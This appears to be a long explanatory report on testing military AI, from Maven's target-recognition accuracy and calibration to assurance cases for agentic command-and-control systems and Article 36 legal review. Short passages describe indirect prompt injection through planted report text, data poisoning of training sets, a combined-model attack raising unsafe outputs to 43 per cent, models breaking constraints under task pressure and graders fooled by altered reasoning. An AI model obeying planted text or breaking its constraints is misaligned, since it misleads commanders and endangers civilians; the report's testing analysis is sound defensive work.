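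Part of the gap may come from people counting different things. Suppose a town contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are tanks. A model flags 60 of the tanks and mistakenly flags 99 of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 1 per cent. It has found 60 per cent of the tanks, but 62 per cent of its alerts are wrong. Government Executive does not define its figures, so they could describe either quantity or a mixture of the two. The figures also come from the officials running the programme, while Manson relied on interviews years later. Nobody has published test records that would settle the matter.

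### How snow changes an average

Maven's most widely quoted scores come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. The Kyiv Independent relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times attributes the same figures to Pentagon data but says they measure accuracy in identifying objects generally, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models tested are now at least two years old, and developers have retrained Maven's models repeatedly.

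They still show how an average can mislead. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in snow, and that snow appears in a share *s* of the images:

overall accuracy = (1 − *s*) × 60% + *s* × 30%

| Share of images with snow | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% (the test set) | 58.5% |
| 20% | 54% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% (a winter deployment) | 36% |

The model and its code are the same in every row. A buyer who sees only the 58.5 per cent figure has no warning that accuracy can fall to 36 per cent. Reporting the two conditions separately would help, but a test set of 1,000 images with 5 per cent snow contains only 50 snowy ones. If the model gets 15 of those right, its true accuracy in snow could plausibly be from 19 to 44 per cent.

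Manson reports in The Wire China that once the algorithms had become good enough in the desert, the Pentagon tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models failed to recognise tanks and could not pick out objects in snow. They also could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, which was a problem because analysts had hoped to use the models to assess battle damage.

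Since 2023 the Pentagon has collected large numbers of images of Chinese ships, and it recently showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson says accuracy at sea is still "not where anyone would want it to be", but gives no figure. On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of spray can interrupt tracking, a problem that a second lens might fix but more images of destroyers will not.

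Maven's team struggled for a long time to say whether its algorithms were better or worse than analysts because it had no baseline for human performance. It also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can scan far more territory than any person and leave the checking to analysts. That is a reasonable defence of a 60 per cent model if analysts do check its results and false alarms don't use up the time the software saves.

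### Ninety per cent confident and 25 per cent right

A target-recognition model can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions without reporting low confidence. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) describes a test of an experimental program that had performed well when its task was to find one surface-to-surface missile, seen at a slant. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor and had it look for several missiles seen from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but confident that it was right 90 per cent of the time. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

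The 90 per cent was the program's own confidence, not a success rate that anyone had measured. In a common design, the model first calculates a raw score for each label and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

With raw scores of 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for car, the confidences are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A combine harvester has no label, but the confidences must still add up to 1, so one of the three wrong labels will get at least a third, and possibly much more. The formula doesn't measure whether the object resembles anything in the training data.

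Engineers call a model calibrated if about 90 of every 100 labels with a confidence of 0.9 turn out to be right. They can often correct overconfidence by dividing every raw score by the same number. In this example, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence for "tank" from 0.84 to 0.63 and leaves the order of the labels unchanged. But engineers choose the divisor using images held back from training, so the correction becomes less reliable the more images in the field differ from those.

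The Air Force program would do badly on the Brier score that Rabanser and colleagues use, where 1 is perfect. If it attached a confidence of 0.9 to every label and got a quarter of them right, it would score 1 − (0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.81), or about 0.39. A program that attached 0.5 to every label would score 0.75. Operators would have been better off without confidence figures, since a rule such as "act only above 0.8" would have let nearly all the errors through.

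The test does not show why the program failed, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Simpson also gave no count of images. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, offers a plausible general explanation, that models become brittle when their training data contains too much from one vantage point and too little from others. An air force cannot easily fill such gaps because pictures of enemy weapons are scarce.

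### Equal scores, different models

Underspecified training, like gaps in the data, can cause such failures. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score equally well on held-back data. They point out that two models with the same design, training data and test score can behave very differently in use.

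A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose every tank in the training footage has tracks and sand-coloured paint, and no other vehicle has either. A model scores each vehicle as

score = *a* × tracks + *b* × sand paint

where each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, and a tank should score 1. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 will fit the footage perfectly. One training run might end with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and another with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Held-back footage from the same desert cannot separate them. In Ukraine, a green tank scores 1 on the first model and 0 on the second, while a sand-coloured lorry scores 0 and 1.

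A real network has millions of weights instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the weights' starting values. They then ran stress tests, using inputs designed to probe particular behaviours. In every area they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging and language, models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests. None of the systems was military, but target recognition relies on the same kind of training.

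They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut raises the test score. One earlier model for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. With underspecification, there can be a sounder model that scores just as well, and developers miss it because the two models' test scores are the same.

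A team can test which explanation applies by training ten copies of the model from different seeds and trying them all on snow. If all ten score about 30 per cent, the training data probably lacks something they need. If the scores range from 30 to 70 per cent, the chosen model's performance on snow has been left to chance, and the team can add a snow test to its selection process. Maven's published scores can't be used to distinguish the two explanations, because they give only one number for each condition.

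### Retraining on data from the field

Maven's team responded to these problems by retraining the system. Defense Daily reported in 2018 that it had a "Train AI" button, which let users adapt it to changing surroundings. Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the team's deputy chief, said the team had trained the algorithm six times in five days on its first deployment to Africa. Government Executive had reported that the December trial took place in the Middle East and included six refinements over eight days, so the two accounts may describe different sites or the same one remembered differently.

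Ukraine was a harder test. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Manson says, the Pentagon redirected satellites, collected images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain their algorithms. The scores that had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent began to recover, but this took time, and she points out that an army most needs the models to work in the opening days of a war. Kraus writes that by May, after some early technical difficulties, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Those totals indicate heavy use of the system but don't measure how many targets the model had identified correctly.

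By then the corps was changing its software in a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback, which Probasco (2024) describes in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The cycle was tied to regular exercises, some of which ended with live fire at practice targets. Soldiers told her team that they had once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. They caught the problem because they knew the system well, were watching it closely and could reach the engineers.

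### Ukraine's AI-guided drones

The AI on Ukraine's small attack drones has to work with one moving camera and a computer small enough for the drone to carry. The main reason to add it is that jamming can cut the pilot's radio link shortly before impact. Terminal-guidance software steers the drone for that last stretch. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a target on the video, and the software keeps it in the middle of the picture as the drone closes in. This software has to track a patch of pixels but doesn't have to recognize it as a tank. A drone that finds its own target needs a trained recognition model, so it has all the same problems as Maven.

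Combat footage should suit such models better than archived video because it shows current vehicles under current camouflage from a drone's approach angle. But it is biased toward targets that crews found. A vehicle hidden so well that no pilot spots it never gets a label, so retraining on strike videos could improve performance on conspicuous targets and do little for concealed ones.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are still camouflaged. He thinks it works better in massive offensives where targets are in the open. His company leaves the strike command to a human operator, as did every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter for the article, which Air Force Times carried. Matviyuk sells semi-autonomous drones, so an unflattering figure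 from him is more credible than a flattering one. But it is still one manufacturer's estimate, given without a test or a definition of "capture".

A success rate can vary greatly depending on which attempts are counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 reach the target area, the software locks on in 30 cases, and 24 hit. A manufacturer can truthfully advertise an 80 per cent success rate by counting only the drones that locked on, but a commander planning an attack needs to know that 24 per cent of the drones launched hit their targets. An independent trial would fix the starting number in advance, use targets the manufacturer had not chosen and count the failures.

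Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 video presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

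### A retrained model is a new model

Each round of training changes the model's weights, so earlier test results may no longer hold. The snow example shows how a team could miss a loss of accuracy. Suppose retraining on summer footage raises accuracy in clear weather from 60 to 70 per cent and lowers it in snow from 30 to 10 per cent. On the test set with 5 per cent snow, accuracy rises from 58.5 to 67 per cent. In the winter deployment, accuracy falls from 36 to 22 per cent.

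Underspecification adds to the risk because a new training run may learn a different shortcut, even if the team adds only a few hundred images. Engineers who have learned one version's weaknesses therefore cannot assume that the next will share them. Operators' habits, such as the drone crew's habit of ignoring tank reports from wheat fields, may also not suit the new version.

Fast retraining also leaves little time to test whether a new version is worse. At six versions in eight days, testers have about 32 hours for each. To detect a drop from 80 to 75 per cent with reasonable certainty, they would need roughly 1,100 labelled objects per version if they used separate samples. They would need fewer if they ran both versions on the same footage, and software can repeat such a test overnight once the footage is labelled. In a new theatre, it usually hasn't been labelled yet, and the analysts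 who could do so are busy with wartime operations.

*Bytes and Battles* (2024), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists regression testing among the uses of test data. Developers rerun old tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. For Maven, that would mean keeping the desert and jungle test sets and reusing them after every update for Ukraine. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) warn that retraining or gradual drift can make a system "un-ready" after it has passed its tests. They want version control, continuous monitoring, and contracts that give armed forces enough rights to inspect and update what they buy.

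Without retraining, Maven's models in Ukraine would have stayed at 10 to 30 per cent. A unit can reduce the risk of retraining by keeping the old version available and running the new version beside it on live footage, without acting on the new version's output, until it passes the old tests and some new ones.

### Checks on data and models

Holland Michel (2021) writes in *Known Unknowns* that the data an autonomous system collects in the field must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data that developers used to build and test it. War interferes with all of these requirements, and he warns that this leads to unforeseeable failures. *Popular Science* contrasts these with failures that tests reveal. If tests show that a camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers know to look for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and no test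 included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the shooting.

Anyone who compared a list of Maven's training footage with Ukraine's climate could have predicted its trouble with snow. Dataset documentation is meant to provide such a list, recording where, when and with which sensor each batch was filmed, who labelled it and what it leaves out. *The Battle with Data*, published by Marine Corps University, recommends that commanders also track how current a system's training is. If the record ends before the enemy's newest vehicle appeared, a planner has a specific reason to doubt that the system will recognise it.

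Auditors can then have a second team relabel a random sample of the data, search for near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets, and count the images for each combination of season, angle and target. They should also look for sabotage. Breaking Defense reports that officials from the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Army have warned that adversaries may feed false data into training sets. Good data is so scarce that organisations share it widely, which makes it easier for an enemy who knows the dataset to deceive any model trained on it.

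Where real pictures are missing, developers can generate synthetic ones, for example by rendering a missile launcher from directly above or adding snow to a summer photograph. Altered copies are also useful for testing. If adding snow changes the model's label, engineers know that the model relies partly on the scenery. But a generator can only reproduce what its makers know. If they guess wrongly how a launcher looks in infrared, the model learns their mistake, much as a dogfighting agent exploits a flaw in simulated physics. Synthetic images are therefore safer for supplementing training data than for proving that a model works, and the final test should use real images.

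Software can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs during use. The simplest method rejects labels with low confidence, but it would have failed in the Air Force test. Another compares the network's internal numbers for a new image with those for the training images. A third runs several copies of the model and flags images on which they disagree, although copies with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong answer. Cruder checks may work better. A rule that compared the sensor and viewing angle with the training record would have caught the Air Force problem before the model labeled any images. Crews will switch off any of these alarms if it goes off all winter, unless the unit has another way to do the job.

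Finally, a unit needs to decide in advance what will trigger a new test, such as a new region, season, sensor or type of target, or any change to the weights. Some changes may also call for a new legal review. A change in performance during use can also be a trigger. If analysts normally reject 40 of every 100 detections and one day reject 55, chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, and somebody should find out what has changed. This check works only if analysts examine each detection. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." If a whole unit works like that, its rejection rate will stay low however bad the model becomes.

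## Testing AI agents for military command and control

Judging whether Maven has labelled a tank correctly comes down to counting right and wrong answers, and counting limits what a test can prove. Suppose a buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Even if the system never fails during the test, the testers need about 2,995 trials. The formula is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

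where *n* is the number of trials and *p* is the failure rate the buyer wants to rule out, here 0.001. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 0.999 chance of getting through one trial, and its chance of getting through *n* trials is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers want a test so long that such a system would survive it only 5 per cent of the time. Solving for *n* gives 2,994.2, which they round up.

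| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the system fails once during the test, the number of trials needed rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. Short tests can rule out only high failure rates. Even if a single unchanged agent had flown all 21 of the X-62A's test flights without a failure, that would rule out only failure rates above about 13 per cent.

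The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a system passes all 2,995 trials, but in use one mission in ten is of a kind the testers never tried, and the system fails 5 per cent of those missions. Its overall failure rate could be about 6 in 1,000, and more trials of the old kind would never reveal the problem.

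Software can run thousands of trials overnight, but a person has to judge the results. Checking whether a system has labeled a vehicle correctly takes seconds, but if an experienced officer needs 20 minutes to judge a battle plan, judging 2,995 plans would take about 1,000 hours, or half a working year.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

Command and control means directing forces. A commander sets the aims, and a staff follows the situation, assigns units and adjusts the plan. The Pentagon wants to speed this up with Agent Network, which it announced on 25 June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The network's AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands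 for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Agent Network builds on Palantir's command software, which also underpins the Maven Smart System, and on Lumbra's software for coordinating agents.

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the Pentagon's agent network will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, and the Pentagon wants units to share it instead of each building their own tools. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes uses ranging from campaign planning to the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and striking it.

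In the announcement, the Pentagon says the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders will make every decision. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", along with "aggressive timelines", but does not give an acceptable failure rate or say who will do the testing. Keeping the decision with a commander removes only part of the risk, because a commander cannot choose an option the agents failed to list.

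Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports some doubts about AI agents. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model does a limited amount of computing for each token, or fragment of text, and will produce false information when a task needs more computing than its tokens allow. An agent can partly avoid this by using ordinary software for calculations, but it still has to pick the right program and enter the right numbers. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but admitted that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

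### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses the assurance case to examine how much confidence today's tests can justify in a system like this. In an assurance case, a claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence is what testers have observed, and an argument explains why evidence from the test supports a claim about the system in service.

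For an agent that maintains a map of ships, the claim might be that it omits a known enemy ship from fewer than one in 1,000 updates. The evidence might be 2,995 correct updates during an exercise in March. The argument would be that an operation in October will resemble the exercise and that the agent will not have changed. Richard and colleagues think AI agents mainly weaken the argument. A programme can complete every required test and report without having a good reason to expect the same behaviour in the field.

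They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted only if the source showed what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. The team sorted the practices into three lifecycle stages: tests of components, tests of the integrated system, and monitoring after deployment. It also sorted them by eight dimensions:

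- how well the system does its job
- its speed, cost and compatibility with other systems
- its robustness in changed or hostile conditions
- the stability of its behaviour across runs and updates
- differences in results between groups or conditions
- its security against attack
- its safety
- the performance of operator and system together

The researchers then examined each practice for assumptions about the system under test and found eight, counting only those that the description stated or directly implied. They compared these with seven properties of AI agents, such as lasting memory and the ability to delegate, and worked through the consequences in imagined command posts. They also interviewed a dozen specialists chosen through personal contacts.

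### Behaviour that nobody can list in advance

Testers cannot try everything, so they divide a system's possible behaviour into classes and sample from each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, leaving the troops exposed. Both moves reassign a unit, so a tester who samples one case from that class may see only the harmless one. Smaller classes would help, but the number of cases to test grows quickly. With 40 units, 20 tasks and 24 starting times, there are 19,200 possible moves and more than 180 million pairs of moves.

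Testers also assume that they know what information the system will receive, but an agent may choose its own sources. An agent that maintains the operational picture for a group of warships chooses which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult, based on its own estimate of where the picture has gaps. If testers simulate fog, the agent may consult different sensors, which makes it hard to tell whether the fog or the change of sensors made the picture worse. The agent also has no reason to investigate a gap that it has not detected.

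The information an agent reads can redirect it. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it may follow a sentence that an enemy has planted in a report as if it were a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Checking that the report has the right format will not catch it.

The third assumption about specification is that the system's connections to other systems are fixed before deployment. In a coalition scenario, another country joins and connects its own agents, which have their own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. For the engineers this is just one more connection, but the certified list of components and the record of which country is responsible for which part of the system are now out of date.

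### How small errors and old memories build up

Two staffs might give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, though neither made a mistake and both plans may be sound. To judge the agent, testers have to run it many times and measure how much its plans vary in content and in the time they take. The variation can grow during a run because each step's output becomes an input to the next.

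Errors build up over the steps of a task. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the agent has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) of completing the task.

| Number of steps | Each step succeeds 99% of the time | Each step succeeds 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
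| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.04 out of 1 on the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. An agent that must complete 50 steps correctly 99 times in 100 can fail on only about one step in 5,000.

Real agents' success rates will differ from this calculation. If an agent catches and repairs half its mistakes, its success rate over 50 steps rises to about 78 per cent. Errors can also cluster, as when one false report causes mistakes at many steps in one run but doesn't affect other runs. Clustering can make more runs succeed than the formula predicts, but it leaves testers with less evidence than they appear to have, because 50 steps that all rely on the same report are closer to one independent trial than to 50.

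An agent's memory can also make test results out of date. Testers normally treat a result as valid until someone declares a change to the system, such as a new software version or a replacement language model, which suppliers now offer every few months. The warships' agent carries its memory from one watch to the next so that the relieving officer inherits a current picture, but it doesn't distinguish its own inferences from observations. Suppose it infers on Monday that an unidentified vessel is a trawler. By Thursday, several watches may have planned on that basis, though nobody has confirmed it. The version number is the same, so nothing prompts a new test, even though the agent now behaves differently from the one tested. Wiping its memory every night would restore the tested agent, but would also make it much less useful.

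The last of these stability assumptions is that the system's objective stays fixed. In another scenario, an agent coordinates headquarters at three levels and reorders their priorities as a campaign develops. It may be responding to new intelligence, as its designers intended, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The two changes look the same from outside. Subordinate headquarters also receive new tasks with each new priority, so a misreading can spread before anyone questions it. Richard and colleagues cite benchmarks in which many leading models broke their constraints when the task pressured them to produce a result.

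### When every part works and the whole does not

Engineers usually test components first and then check how they interact. They assume that a component will behave in the larger system much as it did in its own tests. The planning agent in the study delegates supply, strike options and intelligence collection to three subagents. Each could return a plan that is valid on its own, but the supply plan might have a brigade reaching a river on Tuesday while the strike plan has it crossing on Monday. Testers would not find this conflict by examining any one subagent. Staff officers used to have a chance of finding such conflicts when they talked to each other, but the agents have replaced those conversations.

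In ordinary software, a written specification defines what one component may send to another, and testers can check messages against it. AI agents often send each other free text instead. A report of a "possible tanker" can become a "tanker" after two agents summarize it, and a third agent that receives only the last summary cannot detect that "possible" was dropped.

Combining safe parts can also create new weaknesses. In a 2024 experiment cited by Richard and colleagues, an attacker who used two models together got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. Neither model was a military system, and the attacker chose the combination. Still, the result is a good reason to test the combined system against attack as well as its parts.

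Even when a team tests the whole system of agents together, chance can hide the effect of a change. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. If a team adds a checking agent and sees better plans the next day, the improvement may therefore be due to chance rather than the new agent.

### An officer with fifteen seconds

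The eighth assumption is that a person can supervise the system. That person needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, the authority to stop it and enough time to act. In the force-allocation scenario, the agent's speed determines how much time the officer has for each recommendation. An officer who receives 20 recommendations an hour has three minutes for each, but only 15 seconds at 240 an hour, which is more likely in the middle of a battle.

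As with Maven's detections, a high approval rate can mean that the agent is reliable or that officers have stopped reading its recommendations. Richard and colleagues want units to record how often operators reject recommendations and why. An exercise could also include planted mistakes to measure how many officers catch. If they caught 59 out of 59, the same formula would give 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in 20, at least at the pace of the exercise.

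The study largely does not assess how people supervise agents. Measuring supervision requires experiments on people, which were not among the testing practices the team reviewed. It also requires measurements of the agent's performance, because whether officers trust an agent too much depends on how often it is right. This omission matters for Agent Network because the Pentagon's main assurance about targeting is that commanders remain in charge.

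### Smaller claims that testers might support

For the other seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues propose ten claims and look for methods that could support each. They conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "the planning agent is reliable", but that narrower claims may become supportable as the methods mature.

Developers can narrow a claim about an agent by limiting its mission. Developers of self-driving cars declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, then sample test scenarios from within those limits. A military agent might similarly be limited to proposing supply routes for one brigade, using four named databases. Testers could cover that job far more thoroughly than a broad one such as "planning support". But a battlefield is harder to describe than a road network, and the enemy has a strong incentive to push the agent outside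 its limits.

Software separate from the agent can also enforce rules, much as the X-62A's safety trips do. A checker that requires an officer's approval before the agent reassigns a screening unit, for instance, is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Such a checker can't enforce an instruction as broad as "protect the main attack".

Testers should examine the agent's steps as well as its answer, because a reasonable plan can rest on a wrong query or a lucky guess. Reading thousands of records of these steps takes a long time, so some developers have a second language model grade them. However, in one study, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions increased a grader's false positives by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence the agent's text could exploit this weakness. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to find cases worth a closer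 look, but would not rely on them for certification.

Testers can measure how much an agent's results vary by repeating a task with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory. If the agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 per cent. A score of 86 the following month could easily be chance, but a score of 75 would suggest that something had changed. If testers have recorded every tool response, engineers can replay a run and alter one item in the agent's memory at a time to look for the cause.

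### Evidence with an expiry date

Some test evidence can come only from an agent in service, because it acquires its memories and connections during use. Richard and colleagues therefore propose that test evidence should expire under conditions set in advance, and that a named owner should be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The decision to field the system would remain open to review while the system was in use. For example, an approval might lapse after 90 days, or sooner if the agent gained a new data source or its results moved outside the measured range.

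To see whether an agent has changed, a unit could keep a frozen copy of the certified version and give it a sample of the working agent's live inputs. If their outputs begin to differ, the working agent's accumulated memory is a likely cause. For planned changes, the study cites US guidance on medical devices, which provides for plans that authorise a limited range of modifications in advance. If a team of agents changed, the whole team would need approval again, even if every new agent had passed its own tests.

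Monitoring has to compare the error rate with a fixed reference. An alarm that sounds only when the rate rises by more than one percentage point in a week will not sound if the rate rises by half a point a week, even if it goes from 5 to 15 per cent over 20 weeks.

Units must also be able to correct the information an agent has stored. If a ship labelled as a trawler turns out to be laying mines, the correction has to reach every summary, plan and subagent that relied on the old label. Current designs often fail to update them all, and commanders may act on the old label while the correction is still spreading.

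The hardest part is deciding how much change should end an approval, which Richard and colleagues call a primary unresolved issue. A limit that is too strict will constantly put the agent out of service, while one that is too loose will make the expiry date meaningless. Commanders also need another way to do the work when an approval lapses. Otherwise they are likely to extend the approval mid-campaign, whatever the monitoring shows.

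The study included no tests. It infers the weaknesses from the properties of agents and from published descriptions of testing methods, so it cannot show how much confidence in any particular system has been lost. It acknowledges that classified programmes and informal practice at test ranges may already fill some gaps, and that many of the remedies come from preprints and are untried in command and control. Its case is most convincing on memory and on free text between agents, where it is easy to see how a test result becomes outdated. It is less convincing on variation alone, because human staffs given the same problem also produce different plans. The better reason to treat agents differently from human staffs is that copies of one model can make the same mistake in every headquarters at once.

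### Readiness levels and testing for life

Browne and Bailey start from technology readiness levels, a scale the Pentagon already uses, which runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Engineers designed the scale mainly for hardware. An AI model can reach level 7, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

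The proposal would add five gates, all assessed by an independent team. For alignment, the team would check whether the system's behaviour matches its commanders' goals and rules. For justified confidence, it would check whether tests, including tests under stress, support trust in the system. The governance gate covers oversight and accountability. For data readiness, the team would check whether the training and test data suit the mission, and for human readiness, whether operators know the system's limits and have practised with it. Urgent need might justify fielding a system that only partly meets one of the gates, but the shortfall would be on record.

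The framework includes exercises in which operators show that they can use the system correctly, a human element that Richard and colleagues leave out. Its weakness is that it sets few thresholds. Browne and Bailey suggest that an AI that makes things up in 10 per cent of trials should not pass, but they leave the acceptable rate to whoever judges the mission. They also wrote the framework for narrow systems, such as target recognition and route planning. A single readiness level would be misleading for an agent that gains memories and tools every week, unless somebody kept reassessing the agent.

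In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan call for testing "cradle to grave". Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, so they propose a modular approach, with rules specifying which tests each change requires. A new operating environment might require new field trials, while an altered display might require only trials with operators. They also recommend comparing the system with the people or simpler tools that could do the same job, because an AI that performs fairly well may still be worse than a human.

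The armed forces would field agents gradually. They might approve only some functions at first, or let agents do riskier tasks unsupervised step by step, as hospitals do with junior doctors. A unit might also shadow-test a new system, such as a retrained version of Maven, by running it on live data without letting it act.

Army Cyber Command is trying something similar with agents that help defend its networks. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that the command first ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and later let them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them before the agents move on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that none had yet strayed. That is encouraging, but nobody can calculate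 a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents have completed.

### The cost of waiting

All these schemes take time, and Browne and Bailey concede that extensive testing and training can delay a useful system. The Pentagon's leaders see delay as a danger. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said that "Speed defines victory in the AI era," as quoted by Help Net Security. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to shorten several cycles, including operational testing, and the Pentagon has cut its independent test office.

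There is a serious case for fielding agents quickly. If an agent would warn soldiers of attacks that their current staff miss, every month of testing is another month without those warnings. Davidovic and Regan quote Jack Shanahan, the general who had run Maven, on his fear of facing an opponent with a fully AI-enabled force while his own side has none. They also note that this fear reinforces itself, because each country finds it hard to judge the other's software, assumes the worst and fields its own systems before testing them properly.

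The standard an agent must meet affects both how many trials it needs and whether it can pass. Suppose a human staff misses 5 per cent of attacks and an agent misses 2 per cent. Requiring proof that the agent misses fewer than one in 1,000 would keep it out of service permanently, even though it is better than the staff. If testers need only show that it misses less than 5 per cent, they could run 300 trials and accept up to eight misses. This agent would pass that test about 85 per cent of the time. Running 300 trials may take days, while the 2,995 needed for the stricter standard may take months. The trials would still have to resemble real attacks, and their result would still go out of date.

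A low standard is easier to defend for a small trial than for a whole army. In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, pointed to military operations then under way and wrote that the question about AI-enabled warfare was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley, 2026). If each of them used such a system once a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 3,000 failures a day.

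## Legal review of AI weapons under Article 36

Lawyers need the failure rates that testers measure, because a weapon can work well and still be unlawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances.

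Article 36 binds the states that have joined Additional Protocol I, more than 170 of them, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States, Israel and India have not joined. The Pentagon still reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy, and its Directive 3000.09 adds a separate approval process for some autonomous weapons.

Each state decides who carries out the review, what evidence they need and whether anyone else sees the result. Researchers have found at most a couple of dozen states with a regular review procedure. The others may review weapons informally or not at all. Published findings are rarer still, partly because a frank review would reveal the weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. Outsiders therefore know much more about what reviewers ask than about their conclusions on AI weapons.

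### Judging a weapon before anyone uses it

The review depends on predictability because of two rules about attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Under the protocol, an attack is also indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

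A reviewer may have to apply these rules years before the first launch. This is manageable for an unguided bomb. If half the bombs in a trial land within 50 metres of the aiming point, roughly half will do so in any country, and the reviewer can work out how far from a village the crew must aim. But an image-recognition model's error rate depends on what is in front of the camera, as Maven's team found when it took models from the desert to the Philippines.

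Lawyers make the review manageable by limiting its scope. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a reviewer usually considers only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. If the state later changes those circumstances, it needs further legal advice. A vague description of the intended use, such as "contested areas", can therefore undermine the whole review. Testers need a description they can reproduce, such as "open desert, daylight, little civilian traffic".

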